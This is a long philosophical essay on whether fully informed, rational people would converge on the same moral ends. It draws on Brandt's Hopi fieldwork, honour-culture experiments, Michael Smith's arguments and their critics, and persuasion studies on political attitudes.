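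Other psychologists suspect that people often feel first that an act is wrong and then adopt beliefs that justify the feeling. Such a person might change her answer in an experiment, where she has to accept the stated facts, but find another objection in real life. A result for one issue also may not hold for others. When Cappelen and colleagues told people to assume that a friend and a stranger were equally good people, the instruction made no significant difference to how they judged the division of money.

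### The Hopi and the captured birds

The philosopher Richard Brandt, who wrote the article on relativism, looked for a fundamental disagreement himself. The anthropologists of his day had recorded many strange customs, but seldom what people believed about the acts they praised or condemned. So Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954.

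His most striking example concerns animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt looked for a belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated what many white Americans would consider cruel. His informants did not think that animals were incapable of feeling pain or that a bird that suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

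This is better evidence than a report of the custom alone, because Brandt tested the most obvious factual explanations. But he could rule out only the explanations he thought of. The size of the difference in attitude is also unclear. Many white Americans in the 1950s hunted for sport, and they presumably knew that animals felt pain. Perhaps both groups gave animal suffering some weight and made exceptions for different pastimes. That would still be a difference in ends, though a smaller one than the example first suggests.

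The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects to the method itself. In a 1997 book, she uses Duncker's idea of situational meaning to argue that customs and remarks have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can never be sure that two cultures are judging the same thing. For example, when Brandt described the Hopi birds, he put "pets" and "played" in quotation marks, presumably because the English words did not quite fit.

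In *Ethical Relativism*, Brandt asks whether theft is the same act in two societies with different systems of property, or whether incest is the same act in two societies that count kinship differently. A researcher can try to remove the differences by describing the act in abstract terms, but then the person answering may not understand the question. Even finding out whether a Navajo agrees that something is morally wrong may require knowing whether the Navajo language has a word for "morally wrong."

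But if Moody-Adams is right that these problems cannot be overcome, they affect both sides. Someone who cannot tell whether the Hopi and white Americans disagree about cruelty cannot tell whether they agree either, and the evidence that societies around the world approve of respecting property would be worthless too. The entry on moral psychology makes essentially this reply, and adds that careful interviews can establish quite a lot. That seems right. Misunderstanding is a reason to be less confident about particular cases, and it may weaken the Hopi example considerably, but it doesn't show that cultures share their ends.

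### Insults and the culture of honour

Researchers can avoid much of the translation problem by comparing people who speak the same language. The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that white southerners in the United States still had a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, violently if necessary, or lose his reputation for strength. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Herds are easier to steal than farmland, so where the state could not punish thieves, a man who seemed weak might soon lose his animals.

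Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictitious job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, then laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies assessed, southern employers were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic towards the killer than northern employers were. One southern employer wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in". Replies to the thief did not differ by region, so southern employers were apparently not just more forgiving of criminals. However, the sample includes only employers who wrote back.

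In the second experiment, at the University of Michigan, white male students from the North and the South gave saliva samples, supposedly to measure their blood sugar. An accomplice of the researchers then bumped into some of them in a narrow corridor and called each of them an "asshole". Among the insulted students, the stress hormone cortisol rose by roughly 85 per cent in southerners and 35 per cent in northerners. Testosterone rose by roughly 14 per cent in southerners and 5 per cent in northerners. Among students who were not insulted, cortisol rose by about 40 per cent and testosterone by about 4 per cent, with hardly any difference by region.

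Hormones are only indirect evidence about morality, since a man can be furious and still think he ought to walk away. Nisbett and Cohen's surveys are more direct evidence. White southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence in response to various affronts "extremely justified", and to say that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man". White southern men were also more often involved in killings that arose from arguments, but not in killings committed during robberies or other felonies.

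The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) used this research to argue that some moral disagreements would probably persist among informed, rational and impartial people. They chose the example partly because northerners and southerners have much in common. If these two groups would not converge, people from more distant cultures seem less likely to converge.

### Other explanations of the honour findings

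The philosopher Richard Boyd holds that agreement on non-moral facts would eliminate almost all ordinary moral disagreement. In their entry on moral psychology, Doris and his co-authors find it hard to see which facts could settle the disagreement between northerners and southerners. Both groups would presumably agree that the applicant's fiancée had been unfaithful and that "asshole" is an insult.

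But they might still disagree about consequences. A southerner may think that a man who lets an insult pass will soon face worse, while a northerner may think he will be left in peace. Nisbett and Cohen's history makes this more plausible, because they explain a violent reputation as a means of protecting property. Doris and his co-authors reply that the attitude has outlived the herds and the weak government that made it useful. That could be because southerners now value honour for its own sake, or because they still hold a belief about deterrence that used to be true. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to convince some southerners that men who ignore insults come to no harm, and then see whether they still think less of such men.

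Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, rejects the deterrence theory and describes honour as a set of rules for competing for prestige. If that is correct, evidence about deterrence would probably change little, and the gap between honour and liberal morality is deeper than Nisbett and Cohen's theory suggests. He thinks the lasting appeal of honour supports pluralism rather than the view that there are no moral truths. But a pluralist who grants that honour and restraint are both real values needs a way to decide whether the applicant should get the job, and pluralism alone doesn't supply one.

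Northerners and southerners may also understand the situation differently. One employer may think the man in the bar was being rude, while another thinks he was publicly destroying the applicant's standing. Words such as "insult" and "challenge" both describe and evaluate an act, so it is hard to say how far the two employers agree on the facts. This is a problem for Doris and Plakias, but also for Boyd, whose claim requires separating factual disagreements from moral ones.

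Partiality may also explain some disagreements. People's views about taxes or wages may depend on their own income, and a dispute that exists only because each side wants more money is poor evidence of a difference in principle. Partiality does not explain the letter study, because the southern employers had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger from Michigan and seemed willing to apply their rule to anyone in his position.

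Partiality is harder to judge in disputes about friends and strangers. If being impartial means applying the same rule to everyone, a father who says that all parents should put their own children first is impartial. If it means giving everyone equal weight, he is not, but that definition assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Charges of irrationality can make the same mistake. To dismiss the southern view as irrational, a critic would need evidence of some mental failing besides southerners' holding that view.

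Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) accept that northerners and southerners differ in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult, but deny that this is a real moral disagreement. But in the model above, a difference in strength is enough to produce opposite verdicts whenever something else is at stake, as it does when Ann and Ben give different weights to people on the dole.

Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas, where Linda Abarbanell and Hauser asked people to judge harmful acts and failures to act that did the same harm. Western internet users and Maya living in a nearby town judged the acts substantially worse, but rural Maya did not. Because the harm was identical in each pair, disagreement about its size can't explain the result, and in this respect the study is stronger than the honour research. But villagers may expect more of a bystander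 because they depend more on one another for help. If so, they might judge failures to act more leniently after moving to a town where help was easier to find, and the difference would reflect their circumstances rather than their ends.

Finally, people can know a fact without ever having thought hard about it. Southerners who vividly imagined the deaths that the code of honour causes might abandon it, or they might decide that honour was worth the deaths. Brandt later proposed testing desires by repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Doris and his co-authors say that the burden of proof is on those who predict a change of mind. But their own prediction, that the difference would probably persist, also goes beyond the evidence from the letters and saliva samples, since nobody in either experiment had a chance to reconsider.

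## Whether fully informed and rational people would want the same things

Nobody can test directly whether southerners would keep the code of honour under ideal conditions, because nobody is fully informed or perfectly rational. Philosophers have instead tried to define those conditions and work out what people would want under them.

The answer depends heavily on how "rational" is defined. If being rational includes caring about strangers, then all rational people care about strangers, but only by definition. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, calls this trick too easy to be worth doing. A serious defence of the convergence assumption has to show that people would reach the same final ends by a procedure that doesn't specify those ends in advance.

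Better information changes some desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She would presumably change her mind if she knew, but the desire she lost might be only instrumental.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt described a procedure that could change final ends too. A person repeatedly calls to mind the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they could affect what she wants. Nobody praises her, blames her or hints at an answer. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would fade.

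Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. Suppose a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him as a small boy, even though he knows that most are harmless. If he often pictures friendly dogs and nothing bad follows, the old association should weaken. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the main targets of this method as accidental childhood associations and reactions that have spread from one thing to everything like it. Brandt also expected it to weaken desires that depend on false beliefs, aversions that parents instil artificially (to a decent but low-status job, for instance), and cravings that come from early deprivation, such as an excessive need for money in someone who grew up poor.

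The man who dislikes dogs doesn't dislike them as a means to anything, so this is one way facts could change an end. It also explains why knowing a fact may not be enough. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* discusses a 20-year-old who knows that he will be terrified of lung cancer at 60, but isn't worried because 60 is too far away. He already has the information, so if dwelling on it stops him wanting to smoke, that is because it has become more vivid to him.

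Brandt didn't expect everyone to end up with the same desires. His therapy removes desires that faulty conditioning produced but leaves those that are inborn or that ordinary experience keeps reinforcing. He allowed, for example, that fully informed people might support different moral codes because they differ in benevolence. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that benevolence matters even more than he thought, and that a person who has been through the therapy chooses to live under utilitarian rules mainly because she was already benevolent.

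The result may also depend on where the person lives. If a southerner's neighbours despise men who back down, his experience will keep confirming that ignoring an insult brings disgrace. The same man might lose his attachment to honour in Michigan but keep it in Mississippi, even if he had all the facts vividly in mind in both places.

It is also doubtful that surviving the treatment is what makes a desire rational. Someone who vividly pictured her companions' digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat in company, even though there was nothing wrong with that desire. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* concludes that Brandt found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

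### Ideal observers and informed advisers

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a single judge for everybody. On his account, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Stipulating that the observer has no attachments removes one source of disagreement, since he has no child of his own to favour. Brandt objected that two ideal observers might still react differently to the same act. A father who thinks he owes his own child more than he owes others can also ask why somebody who loves nobody in particular should judge whether he does.

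Peter Railton instead gives each person an adviser of their own. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) examines a version in which something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. I needn't do what this adviser would do in my place. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) discusses Michael Smith's example of why this matters. A man has lost a humiliating game of squash and badly wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But if he tries that in his present state, he will hit his opponent, so a well-informed adviser would want him to leave the court.

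Shemmer points out that the adviser can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. He therefore has to consider how I could rationally come to want it, which depends on what information he could reliably convey to me. So my ignorance affects advice that was supposed to be free of it. In any case, different people's advisers don't have to agree. Railton's account is about what is good for each person, and it could be true even if no two people's idealised desires were alike.

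### Smith's argument in The Moral Problem

Smith did need them to agree. He wanted to explain how moral judgements could be beliefs about an objective matter and still move people to act. His argument in *The Moral Problem* runs roughly as follows, where a "reason" is something that justifies an act and not just something that motivates it:

1. If an act is right for someone, she has a reason to do it.
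2. People have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational.
3. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true beliefs and deliberates correctly.
4. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires as coherent and unified as possible.
5. Reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances, so there are reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances.
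6. They would.
7. Therefore people have reasons, and some acts can be right.

Smith took the three conditions in premise 3 from Bernard Williams, who did not think they would produce agreement. The conditions are very demanding. Someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm rings is being sensible, but if there is no fire, she is not fully rational in this sense because she lacks a relevant true belief.

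Correct deliberation also includes finding the best means to one's ends, imagining the options properly and not being depressed or apathetic. Smith thought the search for coherence mattered most. He compared it to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Hubin gives an example of how this could bring people's desires closer together. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, find none, and come to want everyone to flourish.

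Premise 5 is a claim about what the word "reason" means, and premise 6 is a prediction, which Smith based on the history of moral argument. If premise 5 is true and premise 6 is false, nobody has a reason to do anything, and every judgement that an act is right is false.

The agreement in premise 6 has to include every possible rational being because, as Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, agreement among actual people could be an accident. If everybody on Earth wanted only pleasure, people who had turned out differently could still have agreed on something else. The convergence assumption is much more modest because it is only about human beings. A fortunate accident of human nature would be enough to make it true, so an argument that refutes Smith's claim may not refute this assumption.

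### Tastes and ideals

Smith prefers beer to wine, and more information is unlikely to change that. But he counts a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so he can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at a local bar would give him a reason to go there. Fully rational people could then have different tastes in drink and still all want the same thing, namely that people who like wine drink wine and people who like beer drink beer.

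This is a good answer about drinks, but Sobel shows that it can't be extended to everything. If every preference counted as a circumstance, rational people could all agree on the rule "satisfy whatever desires you have" and still have desires that conflict in any way at all. Sobel uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty as an ideal, since he wants not to be cruel even if he later comes to want to be.

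So Smith's fully rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all the same ideals. This requires much more than moral agreement. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, but don't think that others must do the same. Gibbard calls such commitments existential, meaning that they are choices about what kind of person to be and that the chooser doesn't think rationality dictates them. If Smith is right, either full rationality would eliminate these commitments or people are wrong to think them optional, but Smith gives no reason to believe either.

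Disputes about partiality are hard to fit into this scheme. A woman might count a friend four times as much as a stranger, while a man counts them equally. If her partiality is a taste, like preferring wine, they can both accept that people who share it should give the friend $800 when dividing $1,000 between a friend and a stranger. But if either of them sees it as an ideal, they disagree, and they may also disagree about whether it is a taste or an ideal.

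Strandberg also objects that two losing players can have different reasons because they have different desires. The squash player's adviser tells him to leave the court, while a calmer loser's adviser would tell him to shake hands. Even if we call a desire to hit somebody part of the player's "circumstances", what he ought to do still depends on what he happens to want, which is what Smith was trying to avoid.

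### Whether reasons require agreement

Smith defended premise 5 partly by arguing that people could not disagree about reasons without it. If reasons depended on each person's desires, "reason" would mean reason-for-me when I used the word and reason-for-you when you used it, so we would be talking about different things. Sobel replies that we can both talk about the same person's reasons. What Alice has reason to do depends on what she would want after proper deliberation, and we can be right or wrong about that just as we can about the effects of red wine on the body.

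Smith also argued that the desires people merely happen to have are arbitrary and so can't justify anything. But his opponents dispute exactly this point. Sobel likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and that seems to be reason enough for him to choose chocolate. It would be very strange if his reason to avoid pain disappeared because some rational being didn't share his aversion to it.

I think it is fair to say that Sobel wins this exchange, and Smith has since given up the requirement for ordinary preferences.

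But reasons that vary with people's desires don't help two people settle a disagreement about strangers. One may have good reason to favour her friend and the other may have good reason not to, but they still wouldn't know how to divide money they own together.

### Where the search for coherence leads

Hubin accepts that true beliefs can change final ends. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may learn that they frighten his family, and because he cares more about his family, he may try to stop loving the sports. But his other desires bring about this change, and a person without those desires could learn the same fact and carry on.

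Premise 6 therefore depends mostly on coherence, and Hubin doubts that making desires more coherent improves them. Suppose someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. Her desires would be tidier if she wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake she is making now.

Even if coherence is a virtue, people could become more coherent without becoming more alike. One person might want others to flourish for its own sake, while another wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Both can correct all their false beliefs and organise their desires around these ends, and Hubin sees no reason to expect them to converge.

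Deliberation could also push people further apart. Hubin imagines two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn the facts and look for principles behind their views, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire.

His last objection is about a single person. He calls one set of desires an "admissible successor" of another if someone could get from the first to the second by correcting false beliefs and deliberating without error. He thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires have at least two admissible successors, just as more than one theory can fit the same observations. Suppose a woman favours her friends over strangers but treats compatriots and foreigners alike, and comes to think this is inconsistent. She could stop favouring her friends or start favouring her compatriots. Either change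 would make her more consistent, and she can't choose between them on grounds of coherence.

Most of this targets Smith's claim about all possible rational beings. Hubin grants that actual people might converge because they start out similar or because they tend to seek agreement with those around them, though he is pessimistic about that too. The tax example and the inconsistent woman damage the convergence assumption more than the lover of suffering does, because they involve ordinary people with ordinary desires.

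### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street discusses the extreme case, taken from Gibbard, of an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants above all to make other people suffer. This character, named after the Roman emperor, has no false beliefs or conflicting desires.

Smith's conditions don't seem to exclude Caligula. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and he needs to know this to hurt them effectively. Imagining their pain vividly doesn't put him off, because he enjoys it. He chooses effective means, and his desires are about as unified as desires can be, since they all serve one end. A kind person torn between her family, her work and the poor would find coherence much harder to achieve.

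Coherence over time doesn't exclude Caligula either, although it may count against a man Derek Parfit imagined, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled for Tuesday. Street observes that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict. Caligula has no such conflict, because he wants the same thing every day.

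Caligula may be irrational because he fails to see that suffering is bad, but a standard of rationality that counts this as a failure already includes a conclusion about what to want. Rational people would then agree about suffering by definition. Street thinks instead that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, and she accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. Many philosophers find that conclusion intolerable, which may be a good argument against her theory of reasons but is not evidence that Caligula would change his mind.

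Street also points out that Caligula would have to be very unlike us. Real cruel people usually want other things too, such as admiration, safety or someone's love, and an argument can appeal to these desires. So Caligula is a strong counterexample to premise 6 but only weak evidence about human beings. The example does show that if people would converge, their starting desires must be part of the explanation, because coherence and information alone would not be enough.

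### Why one person may have several end points

All these accounts assume there is a fact about what a person would want if she were fully informed. Three philosophers have questioned this.

Sobel (1994) challenged theories that define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. To judge whether a life would suit her, a person may need to know what it is like from the inside, which may require living it. But living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has been a concert pianist in Vienna can't then find out what it is like to live in a remote village and never have heard of Vienna. Erasing her memory between lives would let her experience each one fresh, but she would still have to compare them afterwards from some particular point of view. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping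 our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995) also argues, in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, that people's personalities affect how they appreciate information. A timid person, for example, may be unable to appreciate what is good about a bold life. If we imagine a fully informed version of her as her adviser, and give that adviser the traits needed to appreciate every option, it is no longer clear that the adviser speaks for her.

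Velleman (1988) raises a similar problem for Brandt. People can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, and these may affect their desires differently. A person might learn about a famine from a table of deaths, a novel or a photograph of one child. All three can be accurate, and the requirement to represent the facts vividly doesn't specify which to use.

The order in which people have experiences could affect what they end up valuing. Suppose Clare counts a friend twice as much as a stranger, a ratio of 2 to 1. Nursing strangers through an epidemic would move her halfway from her current ratio to 1 to 1. Being rescued by friends after strangers had ignored her would move her halfway to 4 to 1. She would end at 2.75 to 1 if the nursing came first, but at 2 to 1 if the rescue came first.

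| Order of experiences | Ratio after the first | Ratio after the second | Friend's share of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, then rescue | 1.5 | 2.75 | $733 |
| Rescue, then nursing | 3 | 2 | $667 |

Clare has the same two experiences in both cases but ends up with different weights. Repeating the experiences, as Brandt recommended, doesn't solve the problem here. If she relives them alternately many times, her ratio will keep switching between about 2 and about 3, depending on which came last. But if each experience moved her less than the one before, so that her ratio became a running average of everything she had learned, it would settle near 2.5 in either order. So whether people have one end point or several depends partly on an unanswered question about psychology.

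A defender of idealised desires can also accept less precision. Few people need an exact ranking of every possible life, and all of Clare's end points favour the friend. Order dependence would be a more serious problem if the end points included opposite answers to a moral question. If Clare could end up either for or against the code of honour, there would be no single answer to what the informed Clare wants, or to whether she would agree with somebody else.

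### Smith's later argument from agency

Smith now thinks that the case for convergence in *The Moral Problem* fails. He had expected moral argument to change people's beliefs about what is desirable, and those beliefs to change their desires. To show what goes wrong, he imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another.

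At least one of them may have started from bad premises. But to say which, we would need to know what is really desirable, and Smith had hoped to learn that from what ideal reasoners agree on. In the book he tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits he couldn't identify these faults without assuming which conclusions were correct.

His new argument begins with what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off its host, so a good parasite is one that does this successfully. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so agents can also do better or worse at being agents. Smith then argues in four steps:

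1. An ideal agent does what she has reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that she would still do it if things had gone somewhat differently.
2. If her reasons depend only on the desires she happens to have, her success is fragile. She may want something tomorrow that she makes impossible today, and other people may get in her way.
3. Her success is more robust if ideal agents all want everyone to have the abilities to learn and to satisfy their desires, and all want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.
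4. The best account of an ideal agent therefore includes these two desires, whatever else she wants.

If Smith's argument works, all possible ideal agents share a desire to help and a desire not to interfere. Their other desires can differ, and Smith no longer objects to those being arbitrary. Caligula can then be criticized even though he is perfectly coherent, because he lacks desires that an ideal agent must have.

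Caligula could admit that he is a poor specimen of an agent and ask why that should bother him. A tapeworm that harms its host efficiently is an excellent parasite, but that gives nobody a reason to admire it or be like it. David Enoch has raised this kind of objection to attempts to derive morality from the nature of agency.

Step 3 is also questionable. My desire not to interfere with other people makes their plans secure, but the security of my own plans depends on their not wanting to interfere with me. Smith gets both kinds of security by supposing that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents. He rightly points out that a tyrant's success is fragile because he could lose his power, but that seems to be a reason for the tyrant to guard his power or encourage restraint in others, and not obviously a reason to restrain himself.

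The agreement is also limited, because the content and weight of the shared reasons are, in Smith's words, "extremely vague". He hopes that further philosophy will make them more precise, and expects that people will have to settle the rest by agreeing on social rules. If someone divides $1,000 between a friend and a stranger who are equally well off, no split seems to interfere with anybody, so Smith's view may leave the choice to the giver. In that case, two people who condemn each other's splits are both mistaken. If the choice is between a stranger in desperate need and a cousin in mild difficulty, the answer depends on the weights, which the argument leaves vague.

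### Objections from the anniversary issue

Smith's 2024 paper appeared in a journal issue marking thirty years of *The Moral Problem*. Most of the other contributors discuss the book rather than his new argument, but some of their objections bear on any theory of idealised desires.

Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, asks how a belief can cohere with a desire. Two beliefs conflict if they can't both be true, and two desires conflict if nobody could satisfy both. Suppose I believe that my fully rational self would want me to help a stranger, but I want not to help. The belief could be true and I could also get what I want, so by this test there is no conflict. Suikkanen agrees that having both attitudes seems incoherent, but Smith never explains why. Without an explanation, Smith can't assume that people who come to agree about what is desirable will also want the same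 things.

Frank Jackson argues in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought* (2024) that Smith should drop the requirement of full information. In his example, a doctor must choose between three drugs. Drug B will almost certainly cure her patient partially. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot find out which. Jackson thinks she ought to give him drug B. But A happens to be the cure, so if she had all the facts she would want to give him A. Jackson may be right about what people ought to do when they are uncertain. His objection matters less for convergence, since the doctor has the same final end, her patient's health, whichever drug she prefers.

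Nathan Howard's *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* (2024) raises an objection using a case in which two parents each see their own child drowning, and there is only one life preserver. Smith's book allows that "It's my child" can be a genuine reason. But if ideal desires converge on what is desirable from nobody's point of view in particular, then either saving each child is equally desirable, and neither parent has a special reason, or saving one is more desirable, and the other child's parent has no such reason.

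Howard proposes that the parents' aims are what is desirable. Anyone can recognise that "that my child is saved" is an aim worth having, but only the parent can have it in the first person. The two parents can therefore agree about what makes an aim good while each has a special reason to save their own child. This makes convergence compatible with parental love, but the parents' desires are then alike only in that each wants their own child saved, so two fully rational parents would still fight over the life preserver.

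## What information and discussion do to people's attitudes

Researchers can't create ideal conditions, but they can give people some facts, an argument or a weekend of discussion, and then check whether participants' views have moved closer together. Nearly all of these studies measure opinions about policies, which in the expected-utility model depend on beliefs as well as ends, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about final ends.

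### What convergence would look like in data

Suppose a survey gives each person's attitude a score *y*, and new information shifts that score by δ. The variance of the new scores is

Var(*y* + δ) = Var(*y*) + Var(δ) + 2Cov(*y*, δ).

Var(δ) measures how much the shifts differ from person to person. The covariance, Cov(*y*, δ), is negative if people who started with high scores tended to move down, or to move up less than everyone else.

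If everyone shifts by the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the spread doesn't change. For example, three people who start at 2, 5 and 8 might all move up a point, to 3, 6 and 9, and still disagree as much as before. If the shifts vary but are uncorrelated with where people started, the covariance is zero and the spread grows. The spread narrows only if the covariance is below −Var(δ)/2.

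That happens, for example, if the same three people each move halfway towards 7, ending at 4.5, 6 and 7.5. Their shifts are 2.5, 1 and −0.5, which have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of −3 with the starting scores. The variance of their attitudes falls from 6 to 6 + 1.5 + 2 × (−3) = 1.5.

The gap between two groups' average attitudes changes by the difference between their average shifts. So evidence that information moves both Democrats and Republicans does not by itself show that it brings them together.

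### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws on many randomised experiments on American political opinion to argue that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts. The effects are small, typically about five percentage points for an op-ed or a video. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains.

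In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues asked some participants to read a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by Senator Rand Paul, who wanted to replace the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5 per cent. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). Among 860 people recruited online, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 journalists, lawyers and other policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively.

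Coppock counts this as parallel persuasion because both parties moved the same way and by only mildly different amounts. But Republicans already liked the flat tax more, and in the online sample the op-ed widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, from just over one point. The extra gap was still there ten days later because the effect faded faster among Democrats. Parallel persuasion can therefore leave people further apart, but this result doesn't show that it generally does, since an op-ed against the flat tax might have narrowed the gap.

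The experiment measured a policy opinion, not a final end. Paul argued mainly that a flat tax would be fair, but also predicted that it would make the economy "roar". A reader who came to favour the tax may have changed her mind about fairness or about economic growth, and her rating doesn't show which.

Coppock excludes messages about who supports a policy, which he calls group cues. If people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between information and endorsements in ten experiments with 85,191 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Information and official guidance moved both parties by similar amounts when they had any effect, while endorsements sometimes polarised people and sometimes did nothing. One outcome was whether people intended to get a booster shot,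 which again is far from a final end.

### Motivated reasoning and the search for backfire

According to theories of motivated reasoning, people interpret evidence to reach the conclusions they want. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed an influential version in which people protect their cultural values, individualistic or communitarian, against scientific information that threatens them. As Coppock reads him, Kahan's theory allows that such information can strengthen the views it contradicts, an effect called "backfire". Backfire would seriously undermine the convergence assumption, since correcting people's beliefs would move their views further apart.

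Evidence against people's views may occasionally backfire, making them hold those views more strongly, but people do not normally respond this way. In a famous 1979 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper reported that supporters and opponents of capital punishment became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock later redesigned the study to assign the evidence at random and found no backfire, and Coppock found none in his other experiments. Porter and Wood tested more than fifty corrections of political misinformation and found none either, though a few researchers have reported it.

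The failure to find backfire effects doesn't refute motivated reasoning as a whole. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues 2023), a written discussion of Coppock's book, Andrew Little argues that motivated reasoning should usually weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence and only rarely reverse it. He thinks motivated reasoning may even be why people don't converge. Jamie Druckman adds that Coppock didn't measure people's motives or study which information they look for. Outside an experiment, people can choose not to read arguments they dislike.

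Diana Mutz asks in the same discussion whether parallel persuasion means the two sides will never agree. That depends on whether they disagree about a fact. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate, and an enthusiast thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. They both read a series of independent studies. Each result is four times as likely if the lunches work as if they don't, so by Bayes' rule each study multiplies both people's odds by four.

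| Studies read | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 44 points |
| 2 | 80% | 98% | 18 points |
| 3 | 94% | 99.6% | 6 points |

Each study changes the two people's odds by the same factor, and they still end up agreeing, but only because they read the same studies and interpret them the same way. Coppock points out that a conspiracy theorist can obey Bayes' rule and still treat footage of a rocket launch as more evidence that NASA faked the moon landing.

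Nothing similar guarantees that people will agree about whether the lunches are worth the taxes. Little and Druckman note that the standard results about learning and consensus usually concern beliefs about facts. Coppock's experiments can't show whether the remaining gap between the parties comes from different ends, because most participants received only a small amount of information once and may have had many other beliefs that it didn't affect.

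### Correcting one false belief

Immigration is a better test, because many people are badly wrong about an easily stated fact. John Sides, writing for Good Authority, recalls a study in which Americans put the foreign-born share of the US population at 28 per cent, when it was 12 per cent. People who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to dislike immigration more. If the mistake causes the dislike, correcting it should make them more favourable to immigration.

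In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) report seven experiments conducted over 11 years. In the first four surveys, between 2006 and 2010, they asked some non-Hispanic Americans to guess the foreign-born share of the US population. They told others the correct figure, sometimes after asking them to guess. They then asked whether the country should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, on a scale from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). Some surveys also asked whether immigrants would take jobs or threaten the American way of life.

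The results were inconsistent. In 2006, people whose guesses the researchers corrected were slightly more restrictive than those who only guessed (3.74 against 3.51), but in 2008, people who saw the true figure were slightly less restrictive (3.53 against 3.83). When Hopkins and colleagues repeated both versions in 2010 with more than 1,800 people, the average effect of the information was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own postal area made no difference either.

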